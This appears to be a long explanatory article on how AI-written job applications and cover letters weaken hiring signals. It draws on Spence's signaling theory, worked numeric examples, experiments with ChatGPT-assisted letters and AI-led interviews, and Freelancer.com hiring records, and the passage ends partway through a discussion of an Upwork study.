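# How AI-written applications and coursework weaken credentials

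## How costly writing reveals ability, in theory

Employers, colleges and teachers cannot observe ability or interest directly, so they have long inferred both from cover letters, essays, coursework and writing samples. Part of that inference rests on the effort that good writing used to take. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce the same documents in seconds. Whether the writing is still evidence of ability or interest depends on why it was evidence before, and economists had a theory of that about fifty years before the technology arrived.

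Some of an employer's dozens of applicants would do the job well and others would not. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) compares hiring under these conditions to buying a lottery ticket, because the employer commits to a wage before learning what the worker can do, perhaps after a long period of training. In the meantime, the employer has other facts about each applicant. Spence called the facts that applicants cannot change, such as their age, "indices", and those they can change at some cost, such as their education, "signals". More generally, a signal is something an applicant does or shows, such as a cover letter tailored to the job, from which an evaluator infers a quality that the evaluator cannot see directly.

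Every applicant wants to look able, so an employer needs a reason to believe a signal. Spence argued that a signal can tell applicants apart only if it costs the more productive ones less to send. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would face the same rewards too and make the same choice, so the employer would learn nothing, however high the cost. A costly signal is therefore one that is informative because it costs more to produce for people who lack the quality, whether in money, time or tedium.

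Spence worked this out for education, with two groups of workers whose productivity is 1 and 2. A given amount of schooling costs the less productive group twice as much as the other. Suppose employers believe that workers have productivity 2 if their schooling reaches a certain threshold and 1 if it doesn't, and pay them those amounts. If reaching the threshold costs the less productive more than 1 and the more productive less than 1, only the more productive will reach it, and employers will find their belief confirmed when they see how their recruits perform. In this outcome, called separation, able and less able applicants choose different signals, so the evaluator can tell them apart.

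The same market can also settle into pooling, in which all applicants send the same signal and the evaluator learns nothing from it. If the groups are equal in size and the threshold is low enough, everyone gets the schooling, because employers assume anyone without it is unproductive. Nobody gains by dropping out, so employers never see evidence against that assumption. Spence concluded that a job requirement can persist even though it conveys no information.

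### A worked example

Suppose an able worker is worth $100 to an employer and a less able one $60, the two are equally common, and competition makes employers pay whatever they expect an applicant to be worth. Writing a tailored letter takes effort worth $10 to an able applicant and $50 to a less able one. Employers who read the letter as a mark of ability offer $100 to applicants who send one and $60 to those who don't. The extra $40 is enough to justify the effort for able applicants but not for less able ones, so only able applicants send letters, and employers can tell the two groups apart.

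If AI cuts the cost of writing a letter to $1 for both groups, everyone writes, employers learn that letters come from able and less able applicants alike, and pay falls to the average of $80. If AI instead cuts the cost to $1 for able applicants and $45 for less able ones, the less able still don't write, so a letter still identifies an able applicant. Letters separate the two groups only when the pay gap lies between the two costs, so cheaper writing does not by itself destroy the signal.

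| Cost to the able | Cost to the less able | Who writes | Pay with a letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $50 | The able | $100 |
| $1 | $45 | The able | $100 |
| $6 | $30 | The able and a third of the less able | $90 |
| $2 | $10 | Everyone | $80 |
| $1 | $1 | Everyone | $80 |

In the middle row, some of the less able applicants write letters. Writing one costs them $30, which would be worthwhile if a letter still brought $100, but each one who writes lowers what employers will pay for a letter. Once that pay falls to $90, a less able applicant nets $60 with or without writing, so no more of them have a reason to write.

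In the $2 and $10 case, writing still costs the others five times as much as it costs the able, but the letter fails to separate them. As Spence pointed out, signaling requires both a difference in costs and an available signal at the right level of cost. An employer could bring the costs back to $10 and $50 by asking for five times as much writing, but only if AI has cut the cost of writing in the same proportion for everyone. If AI has made the costs equal, as in the last row, no amount of extra writing will separate the applicants.

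In the example, the collapse of the signal hurts the able but leaves the two groups better off in total. Before AI, the able keep $90 after effort and the less able keep $60. Once a letter takes everyone $1 of effort, both keep $79. The able lose $11 and the less able gain $19, so a pair made up of one of each gains $8, which is the effort saved by putting $2 into letters instead of $10. Output stays the same because the same people do the same work. The letters had only moved pay from the less able to the able, and used up effort in doing so. In Spence's own example, when the two groups are equal in size, even the more productive workers would do better without signaling, because schooling costs them more than it raises their pay above the average wage.

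Spence accepted the objection that knowing who is able helps put the right people in the right jobs. Including this benefit reverses the example's result. Suppose employers have room for only half the applicants, and the rest find other work where everyone produces $60, regardless of ability. If letters separate the able from the less able, the able get the places and each pair of applicants produces $160. If everyone writes the letters, employers in effect choose at random and the average pair produces $140. The $20 of lost output exceeds the $8 of saved effort.

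So losing the signal harms society only where knowing workers' ability improves who does which job, and even there something else may match workers to jobs. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, point out that if the most able workers could also do the job most cheaply, competition on wages alone would select them. But on the freelance platform they studied, more able workers tended to have higher costs, and they estimate that losing the signal would cut the total gains of workers and employers by 1%.

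### When AI helps some applicants more than others

The letter in the worked example is either there or not. Real letters vary in quality, and AI improves some people's letters more than others'. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, built a model around that unevenness. The quality of an applicant's pitch is a sum:

signal = effort + expertise + AI boost + noise

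The boost is how much AI improves a given applicant's pitch, and it is zero when AI is unavailable. The evaluator knows whether applicants in general have AI but not how much it helped any one of them, and cares only about expertise. Applicants choose how much effort to make, and each additional unit is harder than the last. They earn more when the evaluator believes they are more expert.

An extra unit of effort brings every applicant the same reward, so they all put in the same amount and the evaluator can subtract it. Expertise still shows because it improves the letter directly, whereas in Spence's model able people reveal themselves by choosing to do more. The evaluator can also subtract the average boost from AI, so if AI improved every letter by the same amount, letters would be as informative as before. Letters become less informative when AI helps some applicants more than others,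 because the evaluator can't tell those differences from differences in expertise.

Cowgill and colleagues measure screening accuracy by the average squared gap between the evaluator's belief about expertise and its true value. This error equals (1 − ρ²) times the variance of expertise, where ρ is the correlation between signal and expertise. The error is zero when the correlation is perfect, and it equals the whole variance when the correlation is zero, because the evaluator can then only guess the average for everyone.

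AI's effect on ρ depends on the covariance between expertise and boost, which is positive if experts tend to gain more from AI and negative if they tend to gain less. Suppose expertise and noise each have a variance of 1. Without AI, expertise accounts for half the variation in pitches, so ρ² is 1/2 and the error is 0.50. A boost with a variance of 2 that is uncorrelated with expertise acts as more noise. Expertise then accounts for only a quarter of the variation, and the error rises to 0.75. If the covariance is 1 instead, each extra unit of expertise brings an extra unit of boost on average, and so raises the pitch by two units. ρ² then rises to 2/3, and the error falls to 0.33, below the 0.50 without AI.

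| | Variance of the signal | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 0.50 |
| AI, covariance −1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| AI, covariance 0 | 4 | 0.75 |
| AI, covariance 1 | 6 | 0.33 |

With these variances, AI improves screening once the covariance passes about 0.62. In general, AI helps when the covariance is extreme in either direction, since an evaluator could also learn from a tool that made experts' pitches reliably worse than novices'. Cowgill and colleagues doubt that this happens much in practice. It cannot happen with the variances used here, because the covariance would have to fall below −1.62, and two quantities with variances of 1 and 2 cannot have a covariance below about −1.41.

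A common complaint is that AI makes everyone's writing sound alike. Similarity between pitches can be a symptom of lost information, but it is not a reliable measure of it. In the row for a covariance of −1, pitches vary exactly as much as they did before AI, yet they carry no information about expertise, because AI's help to novices cancels out the experts' advantage. At a covariance of 0, pitches vary twice as much as they did before AI, but the evaluator still learns less from them.

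Applicants work on a pitch in proportion to the weight that evaluators put on it. When the covariance is 0, that weight falls by half, from 1/2 to 1/4, and so does effort.

The theory does not determine whether the covariance is positive or negative. Cowgill and colleagues give an informal example of a positive one. Cleo Abram, who makes popular science videos, and a professional artist each made pictures with and without the image generator DALL·E, and 3,000 people rated the pictures without knowing who had made each one. The tool improved both sets of pictures, but the artist gained more, using prompts that drew on techniques and art history Abram did not know, though a comparison of two people is very weak evidence. When Cowgill and colleagues ran their own experiments with ChatGPT in the spring and summer of 2023, the covariance was slightly negative overall, and access to the tool made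 screening less accurate.

### Skill at gaming the measure

The problem of an uneven boost predates AI. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) describes people who differ in two ways. Each has a natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and a gaming ability, which is how easily they can push the measure above that level. A strong letter may come from an applicant who would have written well anyway or from one who is good at producing what recruiters reward, and a recruiter who sees only the letter can't separate the two traits. As the stakes rise, or as the measure becomes easier to manipulate, people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action. The paper's examples include credit scores, school tests and web searches, but skill at prompting a chatbot also fits its description of gaming ability well.

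An evaluator can limit the damage by giving the measure less weight. In Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), a naive evaluator starts with a weight of 1, which would be right if nobody gamed the measure. People then game it, the evaluator re-estimates, and the weight settles at, say, 0.7, where it fits the data it produces. The evaluator would do better by committing to 0.6, because people would then game less and the measure would become informative enough to justify a weight of 0.75. If natural action and gaming ability are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, the average squared error is 1.00 for the naive evaluator, 0.32 at the settling point and 0.29 under the commitment. Most of the gain therefore comes from re-estimating the weight to account for gaming. Committing to a lower weight is also hard for an employer in a competitive market, who would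 have to leave useful information unused while rivals acted on it.

These models mostly treat gaming ability as worthless to the evaluator, but it can be valuable. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) studies a Brazilian school examination that federal universities began to adopt for admissions in 2009, at different times in different states, so similar students took the same test with different stakes. Where the stakes rose, the score gap between private and public school students widened by about 10%, which is consistent with wealthier students preparing more. Yet the correlation between scores and later success at college also rose, by 10–30%. Private school students had improved across a broad range of skills, many of them useful at college, so their preparation was partly learning. It is less clear that an applicant learns anything by having a chatbot write a letter, though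 an employer who wants staff to use such tools well might reasonably count the improvement in the letter as part of the applicant's expertise.

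## Experiments with AI-written pitches, cover letters and AI-led interviews

To test whether AI helps weaker applicants more than stronger ones, researchers need to know which applicants are stronger, and employers reading real applications can't tell them. In spring and summer 2023, Cowgill and colleagues instead recruited 343 writers whose work experience they already knew, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. About half had worked in either data science or management consulting, and wrote cover letters for a job in each field. The rest were entrepreneurs who knew either retail or education, and pitched a new business in each. Everyone therefore wrote both as an expert and as an outsider. They wrote first without AI, then revised with ChatGPT available.

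The 801 evaluators had experience hiring or investing in the field they judged. Nearly all of them read eight pitches, for a total of 6,440 judgments. They rated each pitch for quality and estimated the chance that its writer had worked in the field, choosing one of five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. They also said how much they would pay for an independent check, such as a background investigation of a job applicant.

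Cowgill and colleagues told evaluators which pitches had AI help. The evaluators rated the ChatGPT pitches slightly higher, at 2.91 out of 5 against 2.83, but on average they put the chance that the writer was an expert at 45% with or without AI. They were worse at telling experts from outsiders when the pitches had AI help, and the researchers estimate that screening accuracy fell by 4–9%, depending on the measure.

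The spread of the errors shows more clearly what evaluators lost. Cowgill and colleagues treated the midpoint of the chosen band as the evaluator's belief and coded experts as 1 and outsiders as 0.

| Squared error | Share of judgments without ChatGPT | Share with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (nearly right) | 22% | 19% |
| 0.09 | 21% | 22% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 22% |
| 0.49 | 19% | 21% |
| 0.81 (badly wrong) | 17% | 16% |

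When the writers used ChatGPT, evaluators made fewer nearly correct judgments and slightly fewer badly wrong ones. These changes almost cancel out in the average squared error, which rose by only 0.003, a difference that chance could easily produce. The 9% figure averages the logarithms of the errors, which gives extra weight to nearly correct judgments. The 4% figure measures how unsure evaluators were, rather than how often they were mistaken. The evidence that ChatGPT made evaluators less certain is therefore stronger than the evidence that it led them to the wrong people.

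The evaluators also had little accuracy for ChatGPT to reduce. Their average error was 0.30 even without ChatGPT, while answering 50% every time would have given an average error of 0.25. Across all the pitches, they rated the writer more than 60% likely to be an expert for 36% of the experts' pitches and 32% of the outsiders'.

Evaluators seem to have noticed that they were learning less. They offered about $39 for an independent check when the writer had ChatGPT and $37 when the writer didn't. The paper's estimates of the increase range from 6% to 9%. In a follow-up survey, people judging job applicants most often chose an interview as their preferred alternative.

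The loss might be larger in ordinary hiring, where employers rarely know who used AI and so can't discount only those letters. But the ChatGPT version was always a second draft, so some of its polish may have come from redrafting.

The relationship between expertise and the boost from AI depended on where the writer came from. Cowgill and colleagues estimated the covariance between the two at −0.012 over the whole sample, which is only weak evidence that outsiders gained more (p = 0.07). It was −0.034 among writers from English-speaking countries, meaning outsiders gained more, and +0.056 among the others, meaning experts gained more. Both estimates were clearly different from zero. There is some evidence that access to ChatGPT made screening more accurate in the non-English-speaking group. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that fluent English speakers can keep questioning the chatbot until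 their pitch sounds expert even in a field they don't know, whereas less fluent speakers can do this only in a field whose English vocabulary they already know. If that is the reason, the experts' advantage among less fluent speakers may fade as chatbots get better at working from rough instructions.

### Better letters without more interviews

No real employer read those pitches. *Labor Market Signals* (2026), by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, studied something closer to an actual application. In spring 2024, 137 job-seeking students in their last semester at Tilburg and Utrecht universities in the Netherlands wrote cover letters for entry-level jobs at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. The best three letters won prizes of up to €500, and recruiters could ask to meet strong applicants.

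A randomly chosen group saw a ten-minute guide to prompting and could then use GPT-3.5, the best free version of ChatGPT at the time. The rest saw a guide to LinkedIn and had no access to chatbots. Two recruiters from the chosen firm graded each letter without knowing that the groups existed.

Access to ChatGPT raised the letters' overall grade by 0.22 standard deviations (standard error 0.12), a gain significant only at the 10% level. The weakest letters improved the most, by about 0.32 standard deviations at the tenth percentile, which narrowed the gap between good and bad letters. But recruiters were no more interested in interviewing the students who had used ChatGPT, and the estimated effect on a student's odds of getting a high interview rating was almost exactly zero.

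Abbas Nejad and colleagues attribute this to which parts of the letters improved. ChatGPT improved introductions by 0.25 standard deviations and closings by 0.28, but recruiters' interest in an interview depended most on the section about motivation, followed by layout and clarity. ChatGPT did not detectably improve the motivation section, although students asked for help with its content in about 73% of their conversations. Nor did it detectably improve layout and clarity. The letters had over a third fewer language errors, which helped clarity, but they used longer words and scored 12% lower on a standard measure of readability.

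This explanation is tentative because there were so few students. The estimated gain for the motivation section was 0.15 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.115, so the true gain could easily have been as large as the gain for introductions. GPT-3.5 was also far weaker than today's models, which may write more convincingly about why a particular person wants a particular job.

Unlike the human graders, ChatGPT consistently gave the assisted letters higher scores when the researchers had it mark the letters by the same criteria, without telling it which ones it had helped to write. An employer who screens with AI might therefore reward letters that human recruiters would not.

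### Whether recruiters can detect AI, and what they do when told

Abbas Nejad and colleagues then chose twelve of the letters, six from each group and evenly spread in quality, and paid 401 recruiters from the UK and other European countries to grade five each. They told some recruiters nothing about AI, and told others that ChatGPT had helped with some of the letters and asked them to guess which. The rest were told which letters ChatGPT had helped with.

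The recruiters' guesses were right 49% of the time, no better than chance, and confident recruiters were no more accurate than unsure ones. This matters for interpreting the Cowgill experiment, because its evaluators had information that recruiters evidently can't get by reading.

Recruiters who knew exactly which letters had AI help graded the unassisted letters higher than recruiters who knew only that some letters had AI help, but they did not mark down the assisted ones. The difference was largest for the strongest unassisted letters, at about 0.25 standard deviations, and the better-informed recruiters were also more willing to interview their writers.

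Recruiters who had heard nothing about AI graded the strong unassisted letters nearly as high as recruiters who knew exactly which letters were unassisted. Recruiters who had only a general warning about AI graded them lower. People who write well on their own may therefore lose some credit when recruiters suspect AI use, and regain it when AI use is disclosed. Most employers are now in the same position as the recruiters with the general warning, who on average already believed that 61% of applicants use AI.

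The evidence for this is thin, however. The strongest third of the sample contained just two unassisted and two assisted letters, so the quirks of a single letter could matter a lot. Even recruiters who had heard nothing about AI graded the two assisted letters about half a standard deviation lower than the two unassisted ones.

Abbas Nejad and colleagues put the results of the student experiment into a model of a job market in which the best firms try to hire the best graduates. In the model, AI-assisted letters lead to worse matches and an efficiency loss of up to 0.8%, close to the 1% loss that Galdin and Silbert estimated for a freelance platform.

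### When help with writing makes ability clearer

An older and much larger experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that writing help destroys information. In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025) studied nearly half a million jobseekers on an online labor market in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A random group got resume help from a non-generative tool, which Deborah Lynn Blumberg, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, described as suggesting improvements to spelling and grammar.

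Wiles and colleagues found that employers hired people with the tool 8% more often and at 10% higher wages. They found no evidence that employers were less satisfied with these hires. If employers had been relying on good writing as a sign of ability, the tool should have misled them and left them disappointed.

Wiles and colleagues conclude that better writing can help employers see a worker's ability without itself being a signal of ability. For example, a programmer may describe relevant experience so badly that an employer misses it, and correcting the sentences makes it clear. In their model, the workers who gain from the tool are able people who write badly. ChatGPT also mostly helped the able among Cowgill's writers from non-English-speaking countries. The two groups may have had something in common, since only about 20% of the jobseekers in the resume study came from English-speaking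 countries.

A chatbot may not have the same effect. The resumes averaged about 70 words and mostly listed work experience, whereas the Dutch students' letters averaged 430 words and dealt largely with motivation. A chatbot can supply an applicant's claims, while a tool that corrects sentences leaves them unchanged. Employers in 2021 also had little reason to doubt that applicants had written their own resumes. The study is good evidence that correcting an applicant's language does little harm to hiring, but much weaker evidence about the effect of AI-written content.

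People who had the tool were hired 8% more often than people who didn't, but some of the extra jobs may have come at the expense of other applicants. Giving everyone the tool would therefore not necessarily raise hiring by 8%.

### Interviews led by AI

Interviews are an obvious replacement for written applications, but interviewing thousands of people for one job is too expensive for employers unless an AI system does it. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested one such system, made by the recruitment company micro1. The system asks each applicant about the skills the job needs for 30 to 40 minutes, follows up on the answers, sets a short coding task for technical jobs, and gives the recruiter a report rating each skill.

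In one trial, 1,108 applicants for four kinds of engineering job completed the AI interview. Some recruiters saw the interview reports as well as the resumes, while others saw only the resumes and an automated score for how well each resume matched the job. Each recruiter drew up a shortlist, and a hiring manager who didn't know about the experiment interviewed the people on it. The hiring manager passed 46% of the candidates chosen with the reports and 29% of those chosen without them, a difference of 17.5 percentage points (standard error 8.5).

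The other trial tested the whole hiring process on 34,493 applicants for a junior software job. The researchers assigned about three quarters of them to start with an AI interview and the rest to ordinary resume screening. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group. Nineteen of those shortlisted from the AI group passed the final interview, compared with twelve from the other group, a difference of 20 percentage points with a standard error of 11.8.

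Those standard errors are large. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 34 points in the trial with 1,108 applicants, and from about −3 to 43 points in the larger trial, where the estimate is based on 70 finalists. Aka and colleagues also measured whether applicants passed an interview, but not how well they did the job. Two of the four authors, Ali Ansari and Nima Yazdani, list micro1 as an affiliation.

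Still, there are clear reasons the reports would help. In the larger trial, about one applicant in eight, or more than 4,000 people, had the highest possible resume score, and there were only a few dozen interview slots. This is close to pooling, at least on the score. Of those who completed the AI interview, 21% had listed a required skill on their resume but could not show even basic familiarity with it. An outside developer who read 60 of the transcripts agreed with 96% of the AI's judgments about whether a candidate had shown a skill.

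The reports appear to improve predictions most for junior candidates, who have less of a track record. This finding comes from micro1's past data on 4,372 candidates rather than from the trials. Aka and colleagues trained one model to predict who would pass the final interview from conventional information, such as the resume score, and another that also used the AI's ratings. They then measured how often each model ranked a candidate who passed above one who failed, where random guessing would score 50%. Adding the ratings raised this from 62% to 79% for junior candidates, and from 78% to 86% for everyone else. All of these candidates had already got past a recruiter, so the gain might differ among all applicants.

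The AI interview also required effort from applicants, as writing a cover letter used to. Three quarters of the people invited did not complete it. Among those who completed it and failed, 21% reported a new job on LinkedIn within five months, compared with 16% of those who never completed it, so finishing may show how seriously someone is looking for work. But Aka and colleagues estimate that applicants spent about 53 hours for every hour that recruiters saved. The interview may also put off the people an employer wants. They cite another trial, with about 3,000 applicants for technology jobs, in which a recorded interview assessed by AI put off the most qualified applicants and women in particular.

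In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested whether an AI interviewer does as well as a human one. They studied 70,884 applications made from March to June 2025 to PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. The AI followed the same interview guide as the humans. Applicants also took a standardized test, and a human recruiter always made the hiring decision.

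Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of the applicants interviewed by AI and 8.70% of those interviewed by humans, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. These last two figures count all applicants, so much of the increase reflects the extra offers. But among people who accepted an offer, those from the AI group were still 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to be there a month later, so the extra offers don't seem to have gone to worse recruits. In a 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the people hired were no less productive.

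Before this result, 61% of the firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI's interviews would be of lower quality. Jabarian and Henkel found that the AI covered more of the required topics and drew out more answers of the kind that predict an offer, which may explain the result. Recruiters may also have judged the AI's interviews differently from their own because they had no part in conducting them. When applicants had a choice, 78% picked the AI, and they had lower test scores on average than those who picked a human.

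PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm and renewed a research partnership with it. Jabarian cautions in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that current voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured jobs best.

Neither Aka and colleagues nor Jabarian and Henkel tested what happens when applicants use AI during the interview. The micro1 system gives each candidate an automated proctoring score, and candidates in the larger trial needed at least 70% on it to earn the system's pass label, but Aka and colleagues did not test how well it detects candidates reading out a chatbot's answers. Jabarian and Henkel mention applicants reading from a script as a risk that AI interviewers must guard against, but they varied only who asked the questions. About three quarters of their applications went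 through the remote process, in which applicants answered by phone from wherever they were. The results of both studies suggest that the interviews were informative despite any cheating at the time, but employers can't infer from them how informative unsupervised interviews will remain once applicants can get good answers from AI as they speak.

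## Hiring records from online freelance platforms

An experiment can give AI to some applicants while the rest of the market stays the same. But once everyone has a chatbot, employers may look for different things and applicants may apply more often. Records from freelance platforms show both changes and include every unsuccessful application, so researchers can compare hiring before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

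### How Freelancer.com works

On Freelancer.com, an employer posts a task, such as building a website, and a budget. Workers answer with a bid (the price they want) and a short proposal that serves as a cover letter. The platform ranks applicants mostly by their past jobs and reviews, which it summarizes in a reputation score, and ignores the bid and the proposal. The employer can message some applicants privately, which counts as a callback in these studies, and then hires one of them or nobody. When the job ends, the two sides rate each other.

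Employers have to choose quickly among strangers. They receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, according to Galdin in *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* (Tuck School of Business). Almost none come from people who have worked for them before.

In April 2023 the platform launched the AI Bid Writer without advance notice. With one click, the tool writes a proposal based on the job post and the worker's profile, and the worker can edit the proposal or send it unchanged. At first only workers on plans costing $8.95 a month or more could use it, and employers couldn't see who had used it. The platform's records show who used the tool, but not who used ChatGPT in another window.

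### What a tailored proposal was worth

Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications for them. They had a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, grade proposals 0, 1 or 2 on nine criteria. Five concern tailoring: whether the worker has read the post, avoided boilerplate, understood the goal of the task, understood its complexity and shown initiative. The other four cover things a worker could reuse from one job to the next, namely relevant skills, evidence of experience, clear English and a professional tone. The total is weighted and rescaled to run from 0 to 18:

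score = 18/28 × (2 × tailoring points + general points)

The tailoring points drop to zero if the proposal is more than 96% identical to another one by the same worker. A copied proposal with full marks on everything else therefore scores 5.1, almost exactly the average before ChatGPT. When Galdin and Silbert checked a small sample by hand, the model's scores differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other.

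Before ChatGPT, scoring one standard deviation higher on tailoring improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as bidding $25.67 less. Between late March and July 2024, it helped only as much as bidding $14.85 less. The drop per point was steeper, from about $9 to about $3, because scores had become more spread out. Employers still value tailoring, since $14.85 is clearly above zero, but they value it much less than before. Galdin and Silbert overstate the change when they conclude that employers no longer value it.

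The platform also records how long workers take between opening a post and applying, which averaged a minute and a half before ChatGPT. Workers who took longer wrote better proposals, and the same worker wrote better ones when taking more time. Proposals written with the AI Bid Writer scored lower when workers took longer. The average score for proposals written with the tool was still 11.9, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT.

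Before ChatGPT, each extra point on a proposal's score was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance that the person hired would finish the job with a five-star rating. In 2024 the score no longer predicted five-star work, but time spent on the application still did, about as well as before. Careful applicants were still better workers, but employers could no longer recognize them by their proposals, so Spence's condition for separation largely no longer held.

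Employers also received more applications per job, with the number rising from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 after it, and each application's chance of winning fell by 55%. Most of the growth came from more people applying. The number of different applicants rose by 46%, while the average applicant sent 23% more applications. Quicker writing probably contributed, but more people may also have looked for freelance work for other reasons, and these figures can't separate the effects.

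### A simulated market without signals

Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market to estimate who would lose if employers could learn nothing from proposals, and fitted it to the records from before ChatGPT. Each worker has an ability and a cost, the lowest payment that would make the job worthwhile. Workers choose a bid and how much effort to put into the proposal, and effort is easier for abler workers. More effort tends to raise the proposal's score, though luck also affects it. Employers estimate ability from the score and from visible facts such as reputation, weigh it against the bid, and hire either the worker who offers the best value or nobody.

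The records don't include workers' ability or costs, so Galdin and Silbert inferred both from workers' choices. They estimated how much a lower bid or more effort would improve a worker's chances, and assumed that all workers had made the choices that suited them best. Under that assumption, someone who works hard on a proposal for a small improvement in the odds must find the effort easy, and the model counts that person as able. "Ability" here is therefore inferred from how people apply, not measured from their work.

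They then removed the proposals from the model. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, and the share of jobs filled fell by 1.5%. Workers lost 4% of their total gains, while employers gained slightly because lower pay more than made up for weaker hires. Together, these changes produced the 1% overall loss mentioned earlier. Able workers with high costs lost the most. Employers hired them 24% less often because they could neither prove their ability nor compete on price.

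These results come from a simulation in which employers learn nothing from proposals, whereas real employers in 2024 still learned something. The simulation also leaves out everything else AI may have changed, such as how well weaker workers do the job and which tasks employers still pay for. The 19% and 14% are therefore estimates of the effect of losing this one signal completely if nothing else changed.

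### Workers with and without the tool

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of the AI Bid Writer using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs on Freelancer.com between January and September 2023. They measured tailoring by the overlap in wording between a letter and the job post, giving more weight to distinctive words. A letter that merely repeated the post would score well, but before the launch the measure did predict who got hired.

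The researchers compared how letters changed among workers who had access to the tool and workers who didn't. Access raised tailoring by an average of 0.16 standard deviations across all letters from workers with access, who used the tool for fewer than one in five applications. For letters written with the tool, the estimated gain is 1.31 standard deviations. Workers who had previously tailored their letters least gained the most, which narrowed the differences that employers had been relying on.

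OpenAI released GPT-4, a much better model than the one behind the free ChatGPT, only five weeks before the launch. Workers who paid for better plans on the platform may also have been quicker to pay for GPT-4, so their letters might have improved anyway. Cui and colleagues allow for a separate change when GPT-4 came out and assume that GPT-4's effect levelled off within a month. This adjustment reduces the estimated effect on tailoring by about a fifth and on callbacks by half.

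The remaining difference is a 5.2% higher chance of a callback, and even this is not robust. Small differences in how the two groups were already changing could easily explain it. The groups were certainly not alike, since workers with access sent about 19 applications per active week and the others sent two.

The change in employers' behavior is much clearer. After the tool launched, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and the drop showed within the first month. The link fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and 36% for letters written without it. It fell by 51% among employers who had hired in the previous three months and 29% among the rest. Employers who couldn't tell which letters were AI-written seem to have discounted them all, and those who knew what applications used to look like discounted them more.

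This part of the study has no comparison group, because every employer on the platform faced the new letters at once. The 52% may therefore include a reaction to GPT-4 or to news about chatbots. Some letters written without the AI Bid Writer were probably written with ChatGPT, so the 36% drop is only a rough measure of how much human writers lost.

Editing AI-written letters may still help workers get hired in a way that tailoring scores don't measure. Workers sent over three quarters of the tool's letters within a minute of clicking the button. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, against an average of 0.44%. Cui and colleagues caution that workers may edit more when a job suits them. If editing helps, it probably isn't by making letters match the post more closely, because AI-written proposals that workers spent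 longer on tended to have lower tailoring scores in Galdin and Silbert's data.

### The shift to reputation

As tailoring came to matter less, the link between reputation scores and callbacks grew 22% stronger. Cui and colleagues found no such change for job offers, but they followed individual workers, whose reputations don't change much in eight months. Galdin and Silbert compared different applicants for the same job and found that reputation also came to matter more in hiring. A reputation score one standard deviation higher was worth as much as a $28 lower bid before ChatGPT and a $46 lower bid in 2024.

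Employers may be choosing workers with high reputation scores more often because the platform lists them first, rather than because they trust reputation more. An employer who expects to learn little from the letters has less reason to read far down the list. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers considered about 17 applications per job after ChatGPT's release, up from 12, although the number they received had more than doubled.

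Newcomers lose out when tailored proposals count for less, because they can't earn a reputation until someone hires them. Before ChatGPT, employers valued an applicant with a high reputation about $87 more than an otherwise similar newcomer. A newcomer could make up about $26 of that gap with a proposal one standard deviation more tailored. By 2024, the same improvement was worth only about $15. Newcomers also faced more competition from each other, sending 21% of all applications after ChatGPT, up from 13% before.

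Newcomers can still bid low. The model implies that over a quarter of workers would have paid to get a job, which Galdin and Silbert attribute to the value of building a reputation. In their simulation, removing proposals shifts hiring much less between reputation groups than between ability groups, so an able newcomer might lose out mostly to less able newcomers rather than to established workers. Starter jobs may also be disappearing. Freelancers in Bangladesh who took part in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) thought AI would replace beginners and basic tasks.

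### Where the records disagree

The simulation predicts lower wages and slightly fewer hires, but Cui and colleagues found no change in either after the launch. The predicted drop in hiring is so small that it would be hard to detect. Wages are a better test, but the data cover only five months after the launch, and letters had lost only part of their value. Over the longer period that Galdin and Silbert cover, the average winning bid fell by almost 5%, from $113 to $108. But bids overall fell by about 4%, so the cause may have nothing to do with signals.

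Unchanged averages can't test the simulation's main result, which is about who gets the work. Cui and colleagues suggest that hiring held up because employers turned to work histories instead. That fits poorly with the model's estimate that reputation and other visible facts explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. If the estimate is right, employers who did this replaced a good signal of ability with a poor one. The share of jobs completed hardly changed in either study, which counts against a large fall in the quality of hires, unless AI also helped weaker workers finish their jobs.

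A study of another platform, Upwork, presents a conflict that is harder to resolve. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to early 2026. They predicted how many contracts each worker would get per quarter using self-description, credentials, reputation and hourly rate. They measured how much each kind of information adds to the prediction, on average, across all combinations of the others. They then compared fields where AI can do much of the work, such as translation, with fields where it can do little, such as photography.

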